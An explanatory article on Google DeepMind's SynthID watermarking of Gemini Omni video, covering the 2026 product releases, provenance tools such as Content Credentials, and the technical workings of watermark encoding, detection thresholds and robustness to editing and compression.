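# SynthID watermarking of Gemini Omni video and Google's May 2026 expansion of provenance tools

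## What Google released and announced in May 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID system hides an imperceptible signal in AI-generated media so that software can later recognise the media as AI-made. On 19 May 2026, at its annual I/O developer conference, Google released Gemini Omni Flash, the first model in its Gemini Omni family, which generates and edits realistic video. Google put the SynthID signal in every clip the model produces. The same day, it began letting people check for the signal in Google Search and promised to add the check to the Chrome browser within weeks. The Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, already offered such checks. Both the watermarking and the checks concern provenance, meaning where a piece of media came from and what happened to it before it reached the viewer.

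Provenance matters with Omni partly because the model can start from real footage. Its output may show a real room with one false object, and a viewer who recognises the room has little reason to doubt the object.

### What Omni Flash does

Omni Flash users can combine text, images, audio and video in a single prompt to generate a video with sound. At launch, the only audio they could supply was a voice reference, but other kinds of sound would follow, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. The model is a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models.

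Users edit video conversationally, typing one instruction after another, and each change builds on the one before. In one of Google's demonstrations, a user uploads a video of a violinist, asks Omni to move the player to a different setting, and then asks for a camera angle over the violinist's shoulder. In another, a person touches a mirror, and Omni is asked to make the glass ripple like liquid and the person's arm turn reflective. Google chose examples that flatter the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the technical summary published with the model, lists complex motion, accurate text and full consistency across edits as things the model still struggled with.

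Clips were limited to ten seconds. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) described this cap as a deployment decision, and according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, Google chose it to make the tool easier to offer to a mass audience. The model itself could generate longer clips, which is relevant to the change in the limit later in the year.

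Google also held one ability back. Omni Flash can change what a person in an existing video says, and Google DeepMind restricted this while it worked out how to offer it safely. Users could still make videos with their own voice through an avatar, a stored digital version of their face and voice. (The headline in The Next Web had the avatars held back, but the article beneath it correctly named speech editing.)

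Subscribers to Google's AI Plus, Pro and Ultra plans could use the model worldwide in the Gemini app and in Google Flow, a studio for AI video. Adults could use it for free in tools closer to the point of publication, namely the YouTube Create video-making app and YouTube Shorts Remix, a feature for making a new video out of someone else's Short (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

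In its launch post, Google mentioned only the SynthID watermark as a safeguard built into the clips. Google DeepMind later wrote on its product page that clips people create or edit with Omni in the Gemini app, Flow or YouTube also carry Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made.

### Later versions and outlets

Businesses got access to Omni on 30 June 2026, through a public preview on Google's cloud platform. Viewers could then encounter Omni video from products without Google's name on them. Adobe, for example, planned to offer the model in Firefly, its AI studio. *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) lists the price as $0.10 per second of video, or $1 for a clip of the maximum length, with the SynthID signal and Content Credentials both on by default.

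On 16 July Google began adding Omni to Google Vids, its video tool for work, on paid business, education and consumer plans. According to the announcement, Google's *Generate higher quality AI video clips and edit any video* (2026), people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas and Illinois could not use Omni in Vids at launch to edit videos that AI had not made. Google did not explain why it chose these places, though the restricted use is the one that can add false parts to real footage.

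Omni 1.1 Flash followed on 27 August. Nangia and Fortin (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, presented it to developers as a set of new creative controls. A single generation still lasted three to ten seconds, at 24 frames per second according to the specification in Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, so a full-length clip has 240 frames. But users could now extend a clip into a longer sequence, so the ten-second cap limited the finished video much less. The model generates video at 360p or 720p and reaches 1080p and 4K by enlarging the smaller pictures (upscaling). TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* put the price for developers at about $0.03 per second for the lowest resolution.

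The cap on clip length rose with Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. Users can ask for any whole number of seconds from three to fifteen, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, and can make changes turn by turn without starting over. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to Ultra, the top plan, got the new version. Free users got some of its abilities in Flow, and fifteen-second clips in Vids at no extra cost. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) also announced a 30% price cut. In half a year, Omni video became longer, cheaper and available in more places, which adds to the number of clips whose origin somebody may want to check.

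### The provenance announcement

On 19 May, Laurie Richardson, Google's head of trust and safety, and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind announced an expansion of Google's provenance tools in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. SynthID checks, which people had already used 50 million times in the Gemini app, came to Search that day and were due in Chrome over the following weeks. The Gemini app also began to read Content Credentials, with Search and Chrome to follow in the following months. Google's recent Pixel phones would attach these credentials to the videos they shoot, as the Pixel 10 already did for photographs. Meta would use them to label camera-shot media on Instagram. OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs agreed to put SynthID in more of their AI output, joining Nvidia, an earlier partner. Google also gave a first group of partners access to a detection service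 for businesses, meant to identify AI media from Google and from other popular models.

### A mark, a record, a guess and a label

The announcement covered four things that people often confuse. An invented example can help distinguish them. A woman films her street, uploads ten seconds of the video to the Gemini app and asks Omni to put the road under a metre of water. The result shows real houses and parked cars in a flood that never happened. She posts it as a YouTube Short. A neighbour records his phone screen while the Short plays and sends the recording to a messaging group.

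The **SynthID mark** ("the mark" for short) is a signal hidden in the flood video's pixels and sound. Unlike a visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, it can be detected by a matching program but not perceived by people. Since the mark is part of the picture, the neighbour's recording may well still contain it, although heavy compression or editing can weaken it until the program no longer finds it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the result does not distinguish media that AI made from media that AI only edited. A successful check of the flood video therefore shows that Google's AI was involved, but not that the houses are real and the water is fake.

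**Content Credentials** are a log of how a file was made and which tools changed it, with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect tampering. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with Google on its steering committee. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares the technology to a digital passport for both AI and non-AI content. The main difference from SynthID is that Content Credentials can show that footage came from a camera. The woman's original footage could carry such a record if she shot it on a phone that supports the standard, whereas the absence of a SynthID mark would not prove that it came from a camera. The weakness of Content Credentials is that the record is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture, so the neighbour's screen recording, which is a new file,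 does not include it.

An **AI-content classifier** is a program that guesses from a video's appearance whether AI made it, for example by checking whether water moves realistically or reflections match the houses. It doesn't need a watermark or a provenance record, so anybody could run one on the neighbour's recording, or on a video from a company that doesn't watermark its output. But the result is an estimate, so the classifier can miss a fake or flag a real video as AI-generated.

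Google's own products blur this distinction somewhat. When Google introduced image checks, Kohli and Richardson (2025) wrote in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would look for the mark and also "use its own reasoning" in its reply. A person who asks the app about the flood may therefore get the result of a mark check and a model's opinion in the same paragraph, which deserve different amounts of trust. Google is stricter on the SynthID Detector, its separate website for checking files, where it tells users, "This is not a general AI detector" (quoted by Rijo, 2026, in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

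A **label** is text that a platform shows beside or over a video to tell viewers that AI made or altered it. It is the only one of the four that reaches people who have not thought to check. A platform can base a label on a mark, a signed record, a classifier's estimate or what the uploader says, and it can choose not to show one even when the video carries a readable mark. If YouTube labels the woman's Short, the label is part of YouTube's page or player, so the messaging group sees the flooded street without it unless the neighbour captured the label along with the picture.

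### From 2023 to the public Detector

Google DeepMind launched SynthID in August 2023, almost three years before Omni's release. It at first marked only AI-generated images, and the company extended it to text and video on 14 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). For a long time, few people outside the company could check for the watermarks. On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website for detecting them, open to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

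Ordinary users could first check images on 20 November 2025, when Kohli and Richardson brought the feature to the Gemini app. Video checks followed in December, according to Rijo, and audio checks before the next I/O in May 2026. The Detector opened to everyone on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026) announced it as a standalone platform in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It recognises marked media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon.

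Over the same period Google published running totals of what it had marked:

| Date | Total marked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion pieces of content | Kohli |
| November 2025 | over 20 billion pieces of content | Kohli and Richardson |
| May 2026 | over 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio | Google |
| October 2026 | over 180 billion images and videos, and 240,000 years of audio | Constantin |

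The table's rows don't all use the same unit, so the growth is less exact than it looks. "Pieces of content" could include text and sound. An October 2025 technical paper by DeepMind researchers reported over ten billion images and video frames, so one short clip might count as much as hundreds of pictures. The last two rows use the same measure and imply about 80 billion new images and videos in 141 days, or roughly 570 million a day.

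Checking is much less common than marking. In October 2026 Google reported more than one million checks a day in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, according to Constantin. That is roughly one check for every 570 newly marked items. The share of marked media that is ever checked is probably lower still, because some checks must be of older files, unmarked files or repeat checks of the same viral clip.

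## How SynthID adds a mark to a picture and finds it again

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for it later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how Google DeepMind built and deployed them. The paper mainly covers still images, though Google had already used the system on video frames.

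The paper's measurements are for SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partner companies, not the system inside Omni. In the May 2026 model card for Omni Flash, Google DeepMind gave no figures for how visible the mark is or how much damage it survives. The paper is therefore more useful for understanding how the Omni mark works than for judging how well it performs.

### Why Google marks pictures after generating them

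A company can mark its AI pictures during generation or afterwards. During generation, it might hide a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Google's encoder instead changes the pixels slightly after the generator has finished. Researchers call this post-hoc watermarking.

Google uses a separate encoder mainly because it has many generators and keeps replacing them. A mark built into generation depends on the model's design and version, so Google would need either a detector for each model or one that recognised all their different marks. A separate encoder can mark pictures from any model, including those developed after it, and one decoder can read all the marks. Google can also update the encoder, switch it off or supply it to other companies without changing its own generators.

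The encoder always changes the finished pixels, so the picture loses some quality. Marking during generation can avoid this. For text, *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes schemes which mathematically guarantee that nobody can tell marked text from unmarked text without knowing the watermark. A post-hoc image encoder has no such guarantee, so its developers have to test whether people notice the mark. Gowal and colleagues countered that marking during generation can reduce the variety of pictures a model produces, which is very hard to test for. With a post-hoc mark, a tester can at least compare the same picture with and without it.

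Gowal and colleagues aimed for the encoder to add less than 10% to generation time. With a still image, the encoder can start only after the generator finishes, but with video and sound, much of the marking can happen during generation.

Post-hoc marking may save computation during detection. To find some marks made during generation, a detector has to run the image generator's process in reverse, which takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues expected decoders to run several orders of magnitude more often than encoders, because social networks and search engines would scan most of the content they handle. So far, people check far fewer files than Google marks, but the forecast also included automatic scanning by platforms.

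### How the two networks learn

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. Call the original picture *x*, the encoder *f* and the decoder *g*, so that *f*(*x*) is the marked picture. The decoder should answer +1 for a picture with a mark and −1 for a picture without one. Let τ be a random transformation, such as a crop or a change in brightness, and let *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) measure how different the marked picture looks from the original. Training searches for the *f* and *g* that

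minimise E[ ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1) ]

subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and E means the average over many pictures and transformations. The first penalty applies when the decoder misses a mark in an altered picture, and the second when it reports a mark that isn't there. The condition on the last line keeps the visible difference below a limit, ε.

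Gowal and colleagues followed an established recipe here. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, an account of a watermarking system from Meta, spelled out the usual steps:

1. The encoder takes an unmarked picture and computes a faint pattern of pixel changes, which the program adds to the picture.
2. The program alters the marked picture at random, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing it.
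3. The decoder tries to read the mark in the altered picture.
4. The program adds up the penalties for reading errors and for visible changes to the original.
5. It works backwards through the decoder, the alteration and the encoder to find out how each network's parameters contributed to the total, and adjusts them slightly to reduce it.

Because step 5 passes through the alteration, the encoder learns patterns that survive cropping or compression. JPEG compression makes this harder because it rounds numbers off, and the program can't trace small changes back through the rounding. Souček and colleagues used a common workaround, which was to give the decoder the compressed picture but ignore the compression when tracing changes back.

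The formula simplifies the problem in two ways. No known formula for *d* matches human eyesight, so developers use approximations and then ask people to judge the results. The formula also averages over random transformations, which suits accidental damage better than deliberate attacks. An attacker would look for the alteration most likely to defeat the decoder, and Gowal and colleagues described training against such worst cases as largely unsolved. They aimed instead to make attacks difficult for people without access to the networks' internals.

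Training can also fail completely because its two goals conflict: making a mark less visible also makes it less robust and harder to decode. When Souček and colleagues required a faint pattern from the beginning, the decoder got 50% of the hidden bits right, the same as guessing. Training succeeded when they started with a conspicuous pattern and gradually reduced it to a fifth of its initial strength. They judged visibility with a third network, trained to distinguish marked pictures from originals, instead of a formula. The encoder learned to avoid patterns this network could detect.

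### Invisibility, robustness and payload

Besides showing that it is present, a watermark can carry a payload, a string of bits that can, for example, identify the model or company that made the picture. To add a payload of *C* bits, Gowal and colleagues gave the encoder a second input, the code *c*, so the marked picture becomes *f*(*x*, *c*). The decoder then has to recover *c* after the random transformation. They drew the codes at random in training, so Google can decide later what the bits mean.

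Developers have to balance the size of the payload against invisibility and robustness. Souček and colleagues measured part of this trade-off on 100 photographs. In one experiment, they exaggerated the pattern 2.5 times before passing it to the third network, which led the encoder to make it fainter. Their score for visible difference fell from 0.44 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means 75% of observers would notice. But after combined cropping, compression and a brightness change, the decoder recovered only 86% of the bits, down from 94%.

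Larger payloads can also distort the picture more. *BiSLW* (2026) presents a method that marks pictures during generation. Increasing its payload from 32 to 128 bits lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of closeness to the original, from 38.82 to 36.34 decibels. That is roughly 77% more squared error in the pixels, but still within the range that the field accepts as imperceptible. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) suggests why a larger payload is also more fragile. The networks in that study spread the bits over the picture in a grid, so with four times as many bits, each has a quarter of the area.

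*WARP* (2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, found that older methods visibly degraded the picture as the payload grew, while several recent ones carried more bits and looked as good or better. The limit then increasingly became robustness, the mark's ability to survive editing. A developer who advertises a large, invisible payload may therefore have given up some robustness.

The picture also affects how well a mark can be hidden. In a frame of the invented flood video, brickwork could hide small pixel changes much better than a smooth grey sky. Gowal and colleagues had particular trouble with logos, pixel art, sparse drawings, slow gradients and black-and-white pictures. If marks must be invisible on all of these, the encoder has to make them less robust overall. They pointed out that Google can skip nearly uniform pictures, which would improve the balance between invisibility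 and robustness for the rest. A picture from Google's AI could then lack a mark even though nobody had removed one.

### Why the decoder reads presence and payload separately

SynthID-O can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The decoder produces one score for the presence of the mark and others for the individual bits, so Google can check whether a mark is present without reading the bits.

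Separate scores are useful because a picture can still count as marked when its payload is unreadable, as PPC Land's *explaining synthid* noted. A complete payload is easier to damage than the evidence that a mark exists. Suppose the decoder reads each of the 136 bits correctly 99% of the time, and errors in different bits are independent. It would then read the entire payload correctly only about 25% of the time (0.99^136 ≈ 0.25). Real errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures, so the true figure would differ, but Gowal and colleagues also found that harsher transformations reduce accuracy more for complete payloads than for individual bits. Developers can compensate by storing the same information more than once, which leaves less room for other information.

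Many other systems have no separate score for presence. They hide a known message in every picture and count how many bits match. When Gowal and colleagues tried this with SynthID-O under their harshest settings, it found about 98.9% of the marked pictures, against 99.7% with the separate score. More importantly, counting matching bits requires knowing which message to expect, and Google wants different payloads for different models and customers. With the separate score, the decoder can recognise a marked picture before anyone knows which model or customer the mark belongs to.

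### Forged marks and old encoders

If the encoder put the same pattern on every picture, a forger could extract it from marked pictures and add it to a genuine photograph. The decoder would then report the photograph as AI-made, which could help someone such as a politician dismiss real evidence. To make this harder, Gowal and colleagues made the pattern depend on the picture. During training, they also added penalties to discourage marks from working on other pictures.

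They also wanted the same model, prompt and random seed to give exactly the same marked picture every time. Otherwise, someone could generate one picture repeatedly and compare the copies to see how their marks differ. But similar, non-identical pictures should get different patterns, so that a forger cannot predict the mark for simple or familiar content.

Some evidence suggests the patterns are less specific than they were designed to be. According to PPC Land, Alosh Denny analysed about 123,000 Gemini images in an independent project published in March 2026 and found fixed frequencies with a constant phase. This would mean many pictures share part of their pattern, which a forger could copy. The result rests on Denny's own measurements, and PPC Land found no published response from Google.

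Gowal and colleagues explored a second defence against forgery. Google could store a compact numerical summary of each picture it generates and trust a mark only if the picture also matches a stored summary. A real photograph with a forged mark should fail this test. But storing the summaries costs money, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete old entries. Older pictures that Google did generate would then lose this extra confirmation.

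Google can replace a decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded and shared. If it releases a better encoder, it still needs to read the old encoder's marks for as long as those pictures circulate. Dropping support for an old version could make a very large number of files unverifiable, because Google has already marked so many.

Supporting several versions makes detection slower and more error-prone. If five decoders each wrongly detect a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, together they could do so in up to 0.5%, unless Google makes each test stricter. A weakness in an old encoder also remains in every picture it marked, so Gowal and colleagues prioritized threats that they could address only in the encoder, before its release.

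### From a score to an answer

Google has to decide how high the decoder's presence score must be before a picture counts as marked. Gowal and colleagues set this threshold by comparing the score with those of pictures whose status they already knew. They kept these calibration pictures out of training, because the networks might do unusually well on pictures they were trained on.

Suppose there are *n* unmarked examples. The p-value of a new file is

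*p* = (1 + number of unmarked examples that score at least as high as the file) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked examples score at least as high as a file, then *p* = (1 + 4) / 10,000 = 0.0005. If Google has set the threshold at 0.001, the system flags the file as marked. If 10 examples scored at least as high, *p* would be 0.0011 and the system would not flag the file.

The threshold limits the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unmarked files that the decoder wrongly reports as marked. If the new file is unmarked and comes from the same kind of source as the examples, it is one more unmarked picture in a group of 10,000. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to have any rank in that group, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. This argument works however complicated the decoder is. Statisticians call the result a conformal p-value. Gowal and colleagues took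 the formula from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021).

A p-value of 0.0005 does not mean there is a 0.05% chance that the file is unmarked. If people checked a million files, of which only 1,000 had a mark, a decoder with a threshold of 0.001 would flag nearly all of those 1,000, along with about 999 unmarked files. About half of the flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would help but would require more examples, since 9,999 examples can never give a p-value below 1 in 10,000. To reach one in a million, Google would need at least 999,999 examples.

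Souček and colleagues avoided calibration by counting matching bits. They assumed that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, each as likely to be right as wrong. Under that assumption, the false positive rate (FPR) for a 32-bit message with at most two wrong bits is 529 divided by 2³², or about one in eight million. Gowal and colleagues rejected such calculations because real decoder bits usually don't behave this way, so the actual rate can be quite different. Their own method avoids the assumption, but it needs very large sets of examples to demonstrate very low error rates.

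Bates and colleagues showed that the guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected, whereas Google would use one set for many files. With 9,999 examples and a threshold of 0.001, the actual false positive rate would typically differ from 0.1% by about a third in either direction. They offered a stricter version that holds with high probability for the set in use, but it can miss more of the cases it is meant to find.

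A bigger practical problem is that the examples may not resemble the files people check. An unmarked pixel drawing might score higher than ordinary photographs, so a calibration set of photographs could underestimate the risk of a false positive. Google can add new kinds of examples without retraining the decoder. It can also include several altered versions of the same picture, though this raises the theoretical limit on the FPR from 0.1% to 0.2% in this example. Gowal and colleagues never saw the FPR rise this way in practice.

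Outside evidence on false positives is limited but favourable. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of 400 images in which OpenAI's checking service found a SynthID mark in 36 AI-generated images and in none of the non-AI images. A test this small could easily have missed an error rate of a few in a thousand.

The system can abstain when a file could plausibly be either marked or unmarked. Gowal and colleagues also computed a second p-value from marked examples, by counting how many of them score no higher than the file. A low value means the file would be an unusually weak example of a marked picture. Suppose 40 of 9,999 unmarked examples score at least as high as a file, and 30 of 9,999 marked examples score no higher. The p-values are 0.0041 and 0.0031, both above the threshold of 0.001, so the system can abstain.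 Abstaining lets Google limit both false positives and missed marks, but some people will get no definite answer.

A similar procedure works for the payload. The system can test each bit separately and combine the results to find which of the payloads in use fit the picture. Several are more likely to fit when payloads are long or the picture has been heavily edited, and the system can abstain then too. According to Gowal and colleagues, the number of payloads that fit is often a good indication of whether someone has tampered with the picture.

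### Whether people can see the mark

During development, members of the SynthID team viewed original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team's target was for them to pick correctly 40% to 60% of the time, close to guessing. The test was demanding because they could zoom in, knew what earlier marks looked like, and included many pictures that were difficult to mark.

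Gowal and colleagues gave outside raters a more realistic test, since people who see an AI picture online don't normally have an unmarked copy for comparison. Each rater saw either the original or the marked version of a picture and looked for visual flaws. The test used 1,000 pictures from Google's Imagen 2 generator, in 25 categories that included the difficult types. The researchers collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method, split evenly between marked and unmarked pictures. They also added ten pictures with obvious flaws and excluded raters who recognised fewer than 70% of them.

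The important measure was how much more often raters reported flaws in the marked pictures than in the unmarked ones. An increase of five percentage points means the mark created visible flaws in at least 5% of the pictures. The true share could be higher, because the count doesn't rise when the mark damages a picture that already had a flaw.

SynthID-O had the smallest increase of the eight methods tested, followed by VideoSeal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp, which is very robust against some kinds of editing, had the largest. Pixel Seal appeared two months later and was not in the comparison.

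Automatic quality measures gave a different ranking. VideoSeal 0.0, an earlier Meta system, did well on them but poorly with human raters. Souček and colleagues later found that it had the best peak signal-to-noise ratio of the nine methods they compared, but that its small flaws were easy to see. Averaging over all the pixels hides a conspicuous flaw in one corner, so the human ratings are the stronger evidence.

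These results don't rule out a faint effect. Gowal and colleagues treated a mark as invisible if the difference between marked and unmarked pictures was not statistically significant. If raters reported flaws in a fifth of the unmarked pictures, for example, 5,000 ratings each of marked and unmarked pictures would not reliably reveal an increase of less than about one and a half percentage points. DeepMind also ran the comparison itself, although it published the prompts, so others can repeat much of it. The pictures were stills of 1536 by 1536 pixels. Omni produces video, in which a faint pattern can become noticeable if it flickers between frames.

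## How the mark works in video, and what it survives

A video is a sequence of still pictures, so Google DeepMind could base its video mark on the one for images. *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes putting the mark into the pixels of every frame. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second gives the decoder 240 chances to find it. But motion can make a faint pattern easier to see, video compression can weaken it, and the decoder has to combine hundreds of results into one answer.

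### Marking the frames and the sound

An encoder that processes each frame separately can mark finished frames while the generator is still working on others, so marking and generation can largely overlap. Google has not published how it divides this work in Omni.

VideoSeal, Meta's openly documented system, saves further computation by reusing each watermark pattern. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) explained in *Open and Efficient Video Watermarking* that the encoder shrinks a frame to 256 by 256 pixels, computes a pattern for it, enlarges the pattern to the frame's original size and adds it. The program then copies the pattern onto the next three frames, so a 240-frame clip needs 60 runs of the encoder. Leaving those three frames unmarked would save just as much computation, but it would dilute the signal when the decoder read the whole clip.

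Copying a pattern across frames can leave what looks like a faint shadow, because the pattern stays still while objects move, and the picture can flicker when a new pattern replaces the old one. Fernandez and colleagues found that longer intervals between patterns hardly affected how well the decoder read the message, but they kept the interval at four frames to limit these flaws. They also warned that a mark can annoy viewers even when standard quality scores are very high, and that researchers still lack a clear measure of this annoyance.

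The sound carries a separate mark. Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an older product page, explains the method for Lyria, Google's music model. SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment, adds the mark to it, and converts the result back into sound. On that page, Google DeepMind says the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes, but gives no figures.

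Since December 2025 the Gemini app has scanned a video's sound and picture separately. In an example from Google, the app finds a mark in the sound between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the picture. Such a result could reveal generated speech added to real footage. Because the picture has its own mark, the decoder can still check the pixels if the neighbour in the flood example replaces the clip's sound with music.

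### From 240 frames to one answer

Google has not published its rule for combining the results from single frames. A simple calculation illustrates why the rule matters. Suppose the decoder wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked frames, and a checker calls a video marked if the decoder flags any frame at all. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 240 unmarked frames would be

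1 − 0.999^240 ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. For a 90-second video, about the longest that the Gemini app accepts, it would be 88%.

These figures are not estimates of Google's error rate. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the decoder will tend to get them right or wrong together. If it always made the same decision on every frame, the false positive rate for the whole video would stay at 0.1%. The actual rate for this simple rule is probably somewhere between 0.1% and the figures above.

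A developer could make the test for each frame stricter. To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-second clip at 0.1%, the rate per frame would have to be about one in 240,000 if errors in different frames were independent. Google would need about 240,000 unmarked examples to set that threshold with the calibration method DeepMind described for images. The stricter threshold would also make the decoder miss more weak marks. Alternatively, the checker could require at least four flagged frames, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm in 240 independent frames to about 0.01%. But four flagged frames in a row may be the same mistake repeated, so the real improvement would be smaller.

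VideoSeal averages the frames before deciding. For each bit of the hidden message, the decoder gives every frame a score, which is positive if the bit looks like a 1 and negative if it looks like a 0. With *T* frames, the program computes

average score of bit *k* = (1/*T*) × (sum of the scores of bit *k* in all *T* frames)

and reads the bit as 1 if the average is above zero. If three frames have scores of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, the average is about +0.13. The program reads a 1, although the second frame pointed to a 0. To decide whether the video is marked, it can then count how many bits match the message it expects.

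Averaging can recover a mark that is too weak to read in any single frame. If errors were independent from frame to frame, averaging 240 frames would shrink their typical size by a factor of about 15, the square root of the number of frames. The benefit is smaller when frames are similar, but Fernandez and colleagues found that the decoder read more bits correctly when it used more frames. They also tried three averages that gave stronger scores more weight. On videos that had undergone combined edits, the best one raised the share of correct bits only from 73.0% to 74.2%, so the simple average seems good enough.

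According to *SKeDA* (2026), developers typically use averaging when they adapt an image watermark to video. *SPDMark* (2025) instead uses one threshold for frames and another for the whole video. Across the settings tested, its decoder detected every unedited marked video and 94.3% to 100% of attacked marked videos. The false positive rate was zero at the default and stricter thresholds, and slightly higher at looser ones.

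### When AI made only part of the video

Averaging the signal over the whole file works badly if most of the file has no mark. If somebody puts ten seconds of Omni video into a 90-second compilation of real footage, only one frame in nine carries the mark, so the average signal falls to about a ninth of its strength.

The Gemini app identifies the parts of a video where it found a mark, so Google evidently does more than average over the file. Google warns that the mark may not be present throughout an identified part. Checking parts separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a checker divided a 90-second video into nine parts and tested the picture and sound of each at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 1.8%. Google could avoid this by making each test stricter, but it would then miss more weak marks.

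Real and generated material can also share a frame. Suppose the woman in the flood example leaves her street dry and only asks Omni to break one window in a neighbour's house. The strength of the mark then depends on which pixels Google marks, and its public descriptions of Omni don't specify this. If the encoder marks the whole of each finished frame, a tiny edit gets as strong a mark as a fully generated scene, and the real houses carry the mark too. If it marks only the changed area, it has few pixels to hide the mark in. A window one tenth as wide and one tenth as tall as a 1280-by-720-pixel frame covers 9,216 pixels, compared with 262,144 in the 512-by-512 pictures in which SynthID-O hides its mark.

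The most direct evidence about small edits comes from Google Photos, where a feature called Reimagine changes parts of a photograph with generative AI. Google acknowledged in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small to mark and detect. The Gemini app's help page also lists "Likely too small an edit" as one reason for an unclear result.

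Neither statement is specifically about Omni. The colour of a background flower seldom matters, but a changed number on a sign or an object added to somebody's hand may reverse the meaning of the footage, even if the edit covers few pixels.

Gowal and colleagues listed marks that cover only part of a piece of media as a problem for future work. WAM, an image watermarking system in their comparison, already offers a partial solution. It can mark separate areas of a picture, and its decoder returns a map of the marked area. The Gemini app's answers divide a video by time, so they don't show which object in a frame Omni changed.

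### How much editing the image mark survives

DeepMind's published robustness figures come from photographs. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, because they considered photorealistic content the most likely source of misinformation. They altered the pictures in 30 ways that people can easily do with a phone or computer, including crops, rotations, filters, compression and added text. One version of the test set the strength of each alteration at random, within a range that left the content recognisable, and the other used the most severe setting.

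They kept the same detection threshold for every alteration, because someone checking a real file doesn't know how it has been altered. At that threshold, the false positive rate averaged 0.1% across the most severe alterations. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR), the share of marked photographs that the decoder detected, for SynthID-O, WAM and VideoSeal 1.0, a later version of Meta's system.

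| Alterations | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 88.8% |
| All 30, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 76.8% |
| Spatial changes such as crops and rotations, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 51.7% |
| Combinations of alterations, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31.2% |

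WAM was the next best method overall. The gap between it and SynthID-O was widest for the hardest combinations, where SynthID-O missed about one marked photograph in 50 and WAM missed almost half. No method was best in every category. StegaStamp, for example, found every marked photograph after the strongest noise but only about 15% after the strongest spatial changes.

DeepMind ran this test on its own system, and the comparison may favour it. Gowal and colleagues tuned the alterations while developing SynthID and trained its networks to withstand common image edits, but they used the other systems as released. They also published results for other picture sizes. With the photographs at their original size, 469 by 387 pixels on average, SynthID-O still found more than 97% under the most severe alterations. This is somewhat reassuring for Omni's smallest output, which is 360 pixels high.

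The payload was less robust. After the hardest combinations, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, so a badly damaged picture may test positive even when nobody can tell which model or company produced it.

### What happens when people repost a video

YouTube compresses the flood video on upload, the neighbour's phone records and compresses it again, and the messaging app may compress it a third time. Somebody may also crop it before it reaches the group. The photograph test suggests that if Omni's mark is as robust as SynthID-O's, it would usually stay readable in a frame after cropping, scaling and moderate loss of quality. But the test used still pictures, so it did not include video compression.

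JPEG compresses each picture on its own, but a video codec, the program that compresses and decompresses video, also uses similarities between frames. It stores some frames nearly complete and builds the others largely from their neighbours, discarding much of the small detail. This can erase a watermark made of faint pixel changes. According to *COVER* (2026), almost every real video must go through codec compression, and existing watermarks still don't handle it well. The paper proposes hiding the message in a neural network's compact representation of the video, because fine pixel detail is too fragile.

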